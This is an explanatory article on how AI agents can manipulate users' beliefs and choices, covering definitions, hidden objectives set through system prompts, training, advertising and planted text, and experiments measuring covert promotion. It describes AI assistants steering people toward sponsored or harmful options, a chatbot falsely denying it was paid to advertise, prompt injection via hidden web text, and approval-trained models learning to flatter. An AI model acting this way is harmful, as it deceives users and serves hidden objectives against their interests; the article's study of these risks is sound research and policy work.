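# AI agents as manipulators: how they can steer beliefs and emotions, and how this is measured and governed

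## What it means for an AI agent to act as a manipulator

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps. Most current agents run on large language models, converse with people, and sometimes operate other programs for them. An agent manipulates a person when it appears to help them while serving an objective outside their interests, and steers their beliefs, emotions or choices towards that objective in ways they cannot easily see. Philosophers and lawyers debated manipulation between people long before chatbots existed, and AI researchers have adopted much of their vocabulary and several of their unresolved disputes.

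Suppose a user asks an assistant where to put their savings. The company that deploys the assistant, its operator, earns a commission whenever a customer buys Fund A. The operator has written a preference for Fund A into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation and that users normally do not see. The assistant asks sensible questions about the user's plans and then recommends Fund A. This need not be manipulation, since Fund A may be a good choice and the assistant may have given good reasons for it. Whether it is manipulation depends on how the assistant influenced the user, and partly on whose definition one accepts.

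### The manipulator and the contender

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) surveys research on how agents behave and sorts part of it by the roles agents play towards people. In the cooperative roles, an agent keeps someone company, stimulates ideas or helps a person understand something. In the two competitive roles, the agent's objective conflicts with the person's. In one of these, the "contender", the agent opposes the person openly. In one experiment with contenders, people haggled with language models over the price of a car and reached a deal about 60% of the time. They knew they faced an opponent, and some found tricks for exploiting it.

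According to the survey, manipulators act as "seemingly cooperative interfaces while advancing external objectives", and they work by indirect and often opaque means. The savings user thinks the assistant is there to explain things, so they see no reason to bargain or to discount what it says, as they would with a car dealer's negotiating program.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence for this role comes mostly from social media bots. The bots promoted chosen topics, targeted influential or susceptible users, adopted inflammatory tones and spread low-credibility information. They also replied to and reposted one another to magnify the effect. Another study in the survey found that a party could swing a vote by placing a few agents at the right points in a network. None of this evidence involves private conversations with people seeking advice, so the survey describes the role usefully but offers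 little evidence of how well a conversational agent can fill it.

### Persuasion, deception, coercion and nudging

The definitions that best fit conversational agents come from two papers led by Google DeepMind, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026). Both treat rational persuasion and manipulation as two kinds of persuasion. Other writers use "persuasion" only for the rational kind, which makes papers somewhat confusing to compare.

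| Form of influence | How it works | In the savings conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational persuasion | Offers relevant facts and reasons that the person can examine | The assistant sets Fund A's fees, risks and past returns beside those of its rivals, and the user finds the case convincing |
| Manipulation | Bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, often covertly | The assistant picks up that the user is anxious about old age and dwells on that fear until buying Fund A feels like relief |
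| Deception | Deliberately causes a false belief | The assistant states that Fund A has the lowest fees on the market, which is untrue |
| Coercion | Removes the acceptable alternatives | The app refuses to release the user's money to anything except Fund A |
| Nudging | Changes how the options appear without removing any | The app lists Fund A first, with its box already ticked |

Real conversations mix rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound health research but also shames clients about their bodies. An AI assistant could likewise present an accurate fee table and a scare story in the same reply.

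Most of these writers treat deception as a special case of manipulation, so an agent can manipulate without saying anything false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real recent crashes. A savings assistant could similarly steer you away from rival funds with true stories about people who lost money in them, and fact-checking the transcript would not reveal the manipulation.

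The line between manipulation and coercion is less clear than it appears in the table. Carroll and colleagues point out that a search engine decides which options its users consider, and that it could be said to hold coercive power over users who depend on it if it hides results to suit its own objective. Similarly, an assistant that never mentions the cheaper funds limits the options considered by a user who consults nobody else. The user is still free to look elsewhere, but doesn't know that there are cheaper funds to look for.

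Nudges are the most contested case. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, judge a nudge by whether it is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness in people's decision-making or tries to correct one. A prominent fee label passes this test. The ticked box looks worse, since it relies on inertia and most people will not notice its effect. Defenders of nudging reply that some arrangement is unavoidable, and an assistant does have to name one fund first. Robert Noggle responds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) that passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into one another, but this does not excuse a man who uses the crush to push a rival for a job out just before the door closes. An operator that puts Fund A first because of the commission is in much the same position.

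### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation is hidden influence. In their full definition, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by targeting and exploiting a vulnerability in how that person decides. Influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Their argument starts from the fact that people live among countless influences without feeling manipulated, because they can usually notice an influence and allow for it. A user can correct for an assistant playing on their fear of poverty only if they realise it is doing so.

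The usual objection is that people often manipulate others openly. Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are hard for the target to miss. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* gives more detailed cases. In one, borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice's father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she takes a trip to New York. He knows this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels. In another, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and that profit is the motive, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

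Susser and colleagues anticipate this objection. They suspect that an overt guilt-tripper has usually tried and failed to hide the tactic, which would make it attempted manipulation. That may be true of clumsy salespeople, but not of Janice's father, who made no effort to conceal anything.

Klenk also gives an argument that does not rest on intuitions about cases. If manipulation must be hidden, then an agent has not manipulated a target who sees through the attempt, so whether manipulation occurred depends on the target's alertness, or even luck. Victims who could have noticed would seem to share the blame, and policymakers would have an excuse to educate users and leave manipulators alone. This argument seems weaker than the cases. Susser and colleagues call attempted covertness central to manipulation and say only that the manipulator has not *succeeded* when the target is aware, so they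 can still condemn the attempt. Klenk takes them to have ruled this reply out, but the sentence Klenk relies on is about success.

Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something, and does not care whether the chosen method reveals to that person any reasons there are for it. Suppose the savings assistant chooses its sentences by how well they sell Fund A, and would have used the same sentences even if they revealed no reason to buy. On this account it manipulates, even if the operator is open about the commission. The definition is broad enough to include parents who steer a small child without explaining themselves. Klenk accepts this by treating manipulation as morally neutral, so identifying the wrongful cases requires a further criterion.

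A third option also defines manipulation by what is hidden, but in this case the manipulator always hides their real intentions by projecting different ones. Noggle objects that a teenager nagging for a new phone conceals no intention. The proposal probably fails as a general definition for that reason, but it describes the manipulator role well, because the role includes pretending to cooperate.

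For AI agents, much of the disagreement is about disclosure. If the operator adds a line to the screen about its commission on Fund A, its objective is no longer hidden. Susser and colleagues would still ask whether the user can see how the assistant's wording influences them, and Klenk would ask whether that wording was meant to reveal reasons. The notice alone is not enough to clear the operator under either view.

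### Four axes, and intent without a mind

Most of these definitions mention intention, but it is not obvious what intention means for software. Carroll and colleagues address this by describing manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

Informally, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. Researchers can make this precise with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for the system's decisions, relevant facts about the world, and the reward, and whose arrows show cause and effect. The system has an incentive to control a fact if a path runs from its decision through that fact to the reward. If a developer trained the savings assistant on sales, a path would run from its message to the user's opinion of Fund A, then to the purchase, then to the reward. A system may have an incentive but never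 act on it because it lacks the data or ability. The path is also the same whether the user's opinion changes because of evidence or because of fear, so an incentive to influence people is not necessarily an incentive to manipulate them.

In the savings example, the commission goes to the operator and the model may never have been trained on sales, which makes it harder to attribute an incentive or intention to the model. *Manipulation and the AI Act (2025)*, a legal analysis, suggests that both can be imputed to an AI system from its designers, the product's purpose, the user, or its foreseeable effects.

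Intent, for Carroll and colleagues, is a matter of behaviour. A system intends to do something if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how doing it affects some objective. They say explicitly that this implies nothing about machine minds or moral status, and that it does not relieve designers of responsibility. The point is to separate a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a single alarming sentence that the assistant produced by chance. One of the tests they discuss, which their co-author Henry Ashton based on ideas from criminal law, has four conditions:

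- the system had alternative actions;
- it can observe when the result occurs;
- it foresees that the action will cause the result;
- the result benefits the system.

The third condition is hard to check without access to the model's internals. Another approach is to test whether a system changes its behaviour when the consequences of that behaviour change. For example, an evaluator could move the commission from Fund A to Fund B, keep everything else the same, and rerun the conversation. If the assistant's frightening stories now all favour Fund B, they depended on the commission rather than the user's needs.

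Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. Janice's case is a problem for this scheme too, because she knew what her father was doing and nobody took away her options. Covertness is also hard to measure, because people can be wrong about what a system did, and asking them whether it changed their mind nudges them towards saying yes.

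Placing an action on the harm axis requires a baseline for comparison. One proposal is that an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. But the savings user might otherwise have left the money in a current account, picked a fund at random, or paid a disinterested adviser. The same recommendation could look good compared with the first alternative and bad compared with the last. Some covert influence also seems to do good. For example, switching organ donation from opt-in to opt-out greatly increases registrations, largely because people stay with the default.

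An early version of the paper combined the first three axes into a definition, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) quotes and builds on. Under that definition, a system manipulates a person when it behaves "as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change them, intentionally and covertly. Because of the words "as if", the system does not need conscious intent. The definition does not require harm either, so an assistant could manipulate a user into investing in a profitable fund. In the published version, Carroll and colleagues describe the possible definitions without endorsing any.

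El-Sayed and colleagues instead define manipulative *outputs* as those likely to change what people believe, prefer or do by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. This definition is much easier to apply to a transcript, since nobody has to establish what the system was planning. But it also counts an alarming sentence produced by chance as manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues worry that definitions that leave out intent are over-inclusive in this way. The definition may be acceptable for screening a model's replies, but it isn't enough for deciding whether an agent is pursuing a hidden objective.

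### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two harms to explain what is wrong with manipulation that leaves someone better off, as in the example of the profitable fund. Process harm is the wrong that manipulation itself does to a person's autonomy or reasoning. Outcome harm is the damage that results from what the person then believes or does.

Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. If the assistant makes an honest case for Fund A and the market then collapses, the user suffers outcome harm but no process harm. If it frightens the user into choosing Fund A, that is process harm even if the fund does well. Akbulut and colleagues add that outcome harm depends on the manipulation working and on the change being against the person's interests. A user who isn't swayed by the attempt to frighten them has therefore suffered only process harm.

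On this view, manipulation always involves process harm, but the harm is *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against the act but can be outweighed by other considerations. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can fall for manipulation and remain fully autonomous, and that anyone who claims online manipulation reduces autonomy needs to show it empirically. This objection has some force here, because Akbulut and colleagues' "always" follows from their definition of manipulation as influence that circumvents or weakens reasoning. The definition guarantees some harm but not how much, and one frightening remark about pensions may do very little to a person's capacity to run their own life.

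There are still practical reasons to track process harm. Manipulative tactics are visible in a model's replies before anyone has acted on them, while outcomes vary with the person. El-Sayed and colleagues note that advice to count calories can help one user and injure another who is already underweight. They also expected process harms to lead to bad outcomes, because people whose reasoning has been impaired make worse choices. But when Akbulut and colleagues later measured both manipulative cues and their effects, the frequency of the cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Developers who count tactics therefore still have to measure the effects on people separately.

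### The parts of the threat

Manipulation by an AI agent has four parts: a party that sets the objective, some knowledge of the target, a means of influence, and a result. Each can vary independently.

In the savings example the operator sets the objective. An advertiser could also set it, as could an attacker who slips instructions into something the assistant reads, or training could produce the tendency by accident. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of thirty experts who listed advertisers, platform operators, model developers and tool providers among the parties that can shape an agent through contracts, default settings and commercial incentives, without hostile intent. Their example is an agent that prompts someone to stand up. The prompt supports the person if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be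 exploitative if the agent issues it mainly to satisfy an insurer's compliance rules, and the user can't tell from the prompt which is the case.

An AI agent can learn about its target from the conversation itself, since someone asking about savings will readily mention their age, income and worries. It can also draw on stored data. Franklin and colleagues note that software can infer psychological traits from people's online behaviour, and single out suggestibility as one that matters for manipulation. A good adviser also needs much of this knowledge, so it is not harmful in itself, but it becomes dangerous when combined with manipulative techniques. Fearmongering, for instance, works better on a person prone to anxiety.

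El-Sayed and colleagues group the means of manipulation, which range well beyond fear, into six mechanisms: building trust and rapport, appearing human, personalising messages, deceiving, applying manipulative strategies such as threats or social pressure, and altering how choices appear. The savings assistant could flatter the user's financial sense, claim expertise it lacks, or quote an expensive fund first so that Fund A looks cheap. The result may be a changed belief, a feeling or a purchase, and it may be delayed. A user who buys nothing today but starts to distrust every other fund may buy Fund A next year.

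People have long dealt with human advisers on commission, who also fit this description. Zhang and colleagues name three asymmetries between people and agents: persistent memory, access to broader context, and hidden objectives. They leave open how these asymmetries affect agents' behaviour, so the asymmetries are grounds for concern but not yet a measured difference.

An assistant with stored memory can return in March to a fear of being made redundant that the user mentioned once in October, whereas a salesperson forgets most of what a customer says. Jenkins and colleagues expect people to disclose more as they come to trust and depend on an agent. They also suggest that slight, persistent influence may be more dangerous than an overt attack because it builds up unnoticed.

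A bank that wants a thousand human advisers to push Fund A has to tell all of them, and some may refuse or complain to a regulator. With an AI agent, the operator only has to edit one system prompt. The agent can then adapt to each user in real time, in far too many conversations for people to review.

The user also can't see the instructions. Most customers can guess that a salesperson earns commission, and they can ask. The savings user can ask too, but the answer comes from the same model under the same system prompt.

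## Hidden objectives set by companies, operators and attackers

The savings assistant got its preference for Fund A from its system prompt. Operators, and people with no connection to them, can also give an agent an objective by training the model further, selling advertising around its answers, controlling the lists it picks from, or planting text where the agent will read it.

| Route | Who sets the objective and gains from it | What the user can see |
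| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | The operator, or anyone able to edit its instructions | Usually nothing, unless the operator publishes the prompt |
| Further training | The developer, or an operator that adapts someone else's model | Nothing in any one conversation, only a pattern across many |
| Advertising contract | The advertiser and the company that runs the assistant | A label, if the advert stands apart from the answer |
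| Ranking and default settings | Shops, search engines and providers of the agent's tools | The options that made the list, but not the ones left out |
| Planted content | An outsider, such as a seller or a fraudster | The answer, and perhaps a link to the page behind it |

### Instructions in the system prompt

A system prompt is easy to change, and developers train their models to follow it. This training is reasonable because most operators' instructions are harmless, such as telling a bank's assistant to stick to banking. But models also follow instructions that cost the user money. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment in which Wu and colleagues gently steered 23 frontier models towards a sponsored flight. Most recommended it, although it cost roughly twice as much.

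The paper then repeats the test on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, and tries prompts that users could write to escape the steering. The most effective, a short request for a table, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in the open-source models and to zero in OpenAI's. The models could therefore set out the options fairly when asked, but a user who trusts the recommendation has no reason to ask.

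Companies usually edit their chatbots' prompts without outsiders knowing. One edit became public in May 2025 because its effects were so clumsy. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement on X that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's reply bot at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to the company, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated xAI's policies and values.

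xAI didn't name the person. It said that they had got around its review process for prompt changes, and it promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The incident is weak evidence about manipulation, since few people are likely to change their minds because a chatbot raises South African politics in a thread about baseball. It does show that one person with the right access could change what Grok told everyone who used it on X. People noticed because the new material was off-topic. If the edit had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, users would have had much less reason to suspect it. Publishing the prompt helps people detect such edits, as long as they can trust that the published version is the one in use.

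### Objectives trained into a model

An operator can also train an existing model on further examples, such as several thousand conversations in which an adviser favors Fund A. The preference is then stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so a journalist who obtained the system prompt would find no mention of Fund A in it.

To detect the preference, someone would have to put the same questions to the model many times, vary the details, and ideally compare the answers with those of the original model. The bank's customers can't do this because each sees only their own conversation. It may not be easy for a regulator either. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a deployed agent may combine a base model, plugins, a retrieval system and memory from different suppliers, and that the logs an investigator needs may belong to another company. They want errors to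 be traceable through every stage, from the selection of training data to monitoring after release.

A company that sets a hidden objective knows what it is training for. Training can also produce manipulative behavior that nobody intended, which is a separate problem.

### Advertising beside the answer

Advertising is the route with the most money behind it. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go subscription. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the programme was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by 31 August and now covers 89 countries. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's reach at 1.2 billion people a week.

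OpenAI promises users that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) calls this "answer independence" and adds that adverts are always labelled and separate from the answer. The company's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says that the advertising system is separate from the chat model, that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter responses, and that by default ChatGPT has no information about which advert is on the user's screen.

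Information does flow from the conversation to the advert. According to EconoTimes, software turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations to find possible matches. A language model that OpenAI has trained further for this purpose also interprets the chat and suggests candidates. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes this model as inferring what the user wants over several turns before an auction decides the placement. So a model with a commercial objective does process what the user writes, but it is used to choose the advert, while a different model writes the answer.

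The system uses the current conversation even when personalisation is off. When it is on, the system can also draw on past chats, stored memories and earlier clicks on adverts. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, and OpenAI says it never sells user data to them. This protects privacy, but if OpenAI's system can find the people who are receptive to an advert, such as those who fear redundancy, the advertiser can reach them without learning who they are. OpenAI says it is building guardrails against narrow targeting. It also keeps adverts away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, and does not show them to users it believes are under 18.

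Money is not on that list of excluded topics, and financial firms can advertise if they meet OpenAI's eligibility criteria. Someone who asks ChatGPT about savings might get an impartial answer with a labelled advert for Fund A underneath. If answers and adverts are kept separate as OpenAI describes, this is ordinary advertising and the agent is not a manipulator.

Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, and the details have already changed. In February OpenAI said that if several advertisers matched a chat, it would show the most relevant one first. Its help page now says the order depends on several factors, including relevance and the advertisers' bids. This change doesn't break the promise about answers. But the promise doesn't rule out less direct influence, because a company that earns money from commercial conversations could gradually shape its assistant to have more of them.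 OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent and puts users' trust ahead of revenue, which would limit this influence if true.

A newer format moves the commercial objective into a conversation. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that OpenAI started testing "Sponsored Agents" with selected US advertisers in September. A user who clicks on an advert can start a labelled chat with an agent that the business sponsors, explain what matters to them and ask follow-up questions. OpenAI keeps this chat separate from the original one. The user knows who is paying, so the agent is closer to a car dealer's negotiating program than to a secret manipulator. However, the experiments described below suggest that a label may not be enough to make people discount what such an agent tells them.

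Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the posts and adverts they see on Facebook, Instagram and its other apps. It said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, sexual orientation or politics for adverts. The change initially excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. In the announcement, Meta did not address whether the assistant's own answers are independent of advertisers. A user who tells Meta AI about a planned hike may see an advert for boots on Instagram a day later, with no easy way to tell which conversation, if any, led to it.

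*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the main assistants and notes that Google places adverts above, below and, in some markets, within AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. Anthropic, by contrast, says that Claude will remain free of adverts, that advertisers will not influence its responses, and that it will not include product placements users haven't asked for. Companies can revise these policies.

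### Rankings and default settings

An agent that shops or searches for someone usually chooses from a list compiled by another system. Whoever controls that list can influence the recommendation without changing the model or its prompt. For example, the agent may argue for the fund it rates best of five, when those five were on the list because their managers paid. Jenkins and colleagues warn that one biased search result can affect an agent's later decisions in ways that are hard to trace to any single component.

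Default settings influence users more directly. Google shows adverts in AI Overviews to everyone by default. OpenAI lets people on the free plan switch adverts off, but they then get fewer messages and lose access to some tools.

Rankings matter more when an assistant reduces the list to one item. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,536 responses to real shopping queries. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a first-person preference for one of them 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. Unlike a page of search results, which leaves rival products in view, a statement of what the assistant would buy does not encourage shoppers to keep looking.

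The audit also found that the recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a request. This instability makes hidden influence harder to find. If an assistant recommends one phone on Monday and another on Tuesday, a user can't tell whether either answer reflects quality, chance or somebody's payment. An auditor has to repeat each question many times to distinguish a commercial preference from random variation, and has to test both the consumer version and the one available to programmers.

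### Text planted where the agent will read it

An attacker can also give an agent a hidden objective without the operator's cooperation. Agents read web pages, emails, reviews and documents, and the model receives this text in the same stream as its instructions. An attacker can therefore place instructions in the material, a technique known as prompt injection. For example, the promoter of a dubious fund might add a passage to its website that tells any visiting AI assistant to describe the fund as low-risk. A human reader might never see the passage, since web pages can contain text that browsers do not display.

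In this case the operator is a victim too, because the assistant may push the fund even if the operator's system prompt has nothing wrong with it and its staff are honest. A seller could also do without instructions and publish large numbers of favourable reviews online for agents to find, and a government could do much the same with political material.

Jenkins and colleagues list prompt injection among the emerging threats to people who use agents, along with a flood of malicious applications on AI platforms. They say supervision often fails to catch such attacks because the person in charge may see only the final answer and miss the crucial page that the agent read several steps earlier. The agent may also act too fast for anyone to review, and may present its conclusion so confidently that it discourages checking. These are expert judgements rather than measurements, so they provide little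 evidence of how often planted text changes the advice that people receive.

### What a hidden objective does to people's choices

These routes matter only if an agent with a hidden objective can sway people. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested this in a randomised trial with 233 participants. About half considered purchases, and the rest considered emotional problems such as a quarrel with a close friend. In each of three scenarios, participants rated four options from 1 to 10, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

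The researchers designed one option to be the best and the other three to be harmful in different ways. In one scenario, a person wants a fitness tracker for at most $150. The best option is a well-reviewed tracker for $140. One harmful option, which the researchers modelled on online scams, is a $130 tracker that has no reviews and is available only by pre-order. The other two are a more elaborate tracker that exceeds the budget and one with a low price but a monthly subscription. For the emotional problems, the harmful options involved withdrawing, venting or blaming oneself.

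Every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and received a description of the participant's personality. They differed in their instructions:

- The neutral agent had to help the participant find the most suitable option.
- The second agent had a hidden objective, in the form of a points scheme. It earned 100 points if the participant ended up preferring one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones, and none for the best option.
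- The third agent had the same objective plus a list of eleven psychological tactics, including flattery, false urgency and guilt.

Sabour and colleagues counted a harmful shift whenever a participant moved from the best option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another.

| | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Objective plus tactics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful shifts, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
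| Harmful shifts, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the agent helpful, financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the agent helpful, emotional | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of influence, financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of influence, emotional | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

The first two rows give shares of decisions, three per person, and the others give shares of participants. The figures come from the paper's supplementary tables, where the financial shifts match those in its results section. The abstract gives different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden objective, which would make the gap between the two agents somewhat smaller.

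The effect is large on either set of numbers. The manipulative agents also deprived people of good advice. In the financial scenarios, the neutral agent moved participants towards the best option in 31.7% of decisions, while the two manipulative agents did so in about 5%.

The list of tactics made no detectable difference to the rate of harmful shifts. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective alone is enough, but that goes a little beyond what they tested. The agent without the list still had instructions to steer people subtly and appear neutral throughout, along with information about their personality traits. The trial shows that whoever deploys a manipulative agent doesn't need to know any psychology, because the model can work out its own methods. It doesn't show that a bare mention of a commission, like the one in the savings example, would have the same effect.

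The sample is also too small to show that the tactics have no added effect. Each group made only 114 to 120 financial decisions, so a true difference of ten percentage points in either direction would fit the data. The tactics may have made the agent modestly more effective in the financial scenarios, where the best option's rating fell by an average of 1.3 points with them and 0.6 without them. In the emotional scenarios, they seemed, if anything, to make the agent less effective. They may also have made the agent easier to spot, since more than a quarter of the participants who faced them in the financial scenarios mentioned signs of influence.

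Most participants still described the manipulative agents as helpful, which suggests that few of them suspected an ulterior motive. This evidence is indirect because the researchers looked for such suspicions in open-ended comments and didn't ask about them directly. Some participants may have had doubts they didn't write down.

The bigger limitation is that participants had nothing at stake. They chose between products without brand names for an imaginary person, and someone spending their own $150 might have looked up the tracker with no reviews. The researchers also excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness, for good ethical reasons, so the trial doesn't estimate the effect on the people one would worry about most. They also decided what counted as harmful. The "best" fitness tracker worked best with Android phones, although the imaginary buyer had an iPhone, so a participant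 could have had a sensible reason to abandon it. This can't explain the gap between the groups, because everyone saw the same options, but it may partly explain why more than a quarter of the financial decisions shifted for the worse even with the neutral agent.

### Covert promotion in an online bookshop

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, and told them they would receive it. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five models from different developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

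| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

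People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so listing sponsored books first had little effect by itself. Doing this in a chat was not significantly more effective than on a search page. Sponsored choices rose sharply when the researchers told the model to persuade. This is the clearest evidence that the danger comes from the objective rather than the conversational format. The five models did not differ significantly, so users can't avoid the problem by switching to another developer's model.

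The last column scores each participant by the share of the books they named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the zeros. Only 22.3% of those who used the persuasive assistant reported any bias, and this fell to 14.6% when the assistant was instructed to hide what it was doing. Those who did suspect bias were usually right about which books the assistant had favoured.

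The assistant persuaded fewer people when it hid its intent. It also personalised its pitches less and described the other books more fairly. An operator that fears exposure might accept the weaker persuasion, because the covert version still attracted far more people to sponsored books than placement did.

The warning and labels reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label on the book but did not connect it with the way the assistant was arguing. The same problem could arise in formats such as Sponsored Agents, although a user who has deliberately clicked through to a business's own agent may be more wary than someone talking to a general shopping assistant.

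The models almost always praised sponsored books, but the tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. Fabrication was rare, so a fact-checker would have found little to object to in most of these conversations, as with the true stories about plane crashes. The models chose their own tactics, so these associations don't prove that the caveats caused people's choices.

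Salvi and colleagues also offered participants a dollar in place of their book. Those who had faced persuasion kept their books about as often as everyone else, which the researchers read as a sign of genuine conviction. But participants may also have been easy to persuade because their preferences were weak. Between 61% and 70% of participants in every group took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so most evidently didn't care much about the book they had picked. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups and hardly at all among those who had used the search page.

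Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, those books were on average no worse than the rest. A hidden objective distorted the advice participants got, which is a process harm, but any outcome harm is hard to identify. The experiment also covered only one session and one cheap kind of product. It is unknown how far its numbers apply to pensions or medical treatment, where larger sums might make people more careful.

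An earlier experiment, *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), tested a chatbot that worked adverts into its answers to all sorts of requests. The chatbot, built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, inferred each user's interests and personality from the conversation and mentioned relevant products. In one reply, it inserted a mention of a design tool into a user's cover letter. Some of the 179 participants used a version without adverts. In the groups that saw adverts, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertising. Several assumed the chatbot had named well-known companies because they were popular, and some mistook the advertisers' links for references.

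Among the GPT-4o users, those who got unlabelled adverts rated the chatbot more credible and helpful than those who got none. When the researchers added a "sponsored" notice modelled on Google's, about half of the people who could have seen it missed it, and only a handful clicked on it. These are old models. The chatbot also advertised at every remotely suitable opportunity, so a commercial product that advertised less often might be even harder to catch.

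Far more people questioned the chatbot about the adverts than clicked on the notice, but it did not always answer truthfully. When one participant asked whether it was being paid to advertise, it said no.

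## How training can produce manipulation that nobody intended

An agent can also acquire an objective that nobody chose for it. Developers want assistants that help people, but help is hard to measure, so they often train on approval instead, using paid raters' comparisons of replies or users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Helpful replies usually win approval, but when a less helpful reply wins more, training favours it, and some ways of winning approval are manipulative.

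### From approval to influence

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text and then adjust it by reinforcement learning. In this second stage the model writes replies, each reply receives a number called a reward, and the training procedure makes high-reward replies more likely. When the reward is a user's approval, it arises in four steps:

1. The model sends a message.
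2. The message changes the user's state, meaning what they believe, how they feel or what they decide to do.
3. The user, now in that new state, rates the model.
4. The rating becomes the reward.

As a causal diagram, this is a single chain: message → user's state → rating → reward. In symbols, let s be the user's state before the message, a the message, and s′ the state afterwards. Training searches for the policy π, a rule for choosing messages, that maximises

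J(π) = E[R(s′)], where a ∼ π(s) and s′ ∼ T(s, a).

T describes how messages change people, R is the rating a person gives in a particular state, and E averages over users and chance. The formula contains no term for how the user got from state s to state s′, so training reinforces whatever earns the higher rating, whether that is a clear explanation of fees or a compliment on the user's instinct for markets.

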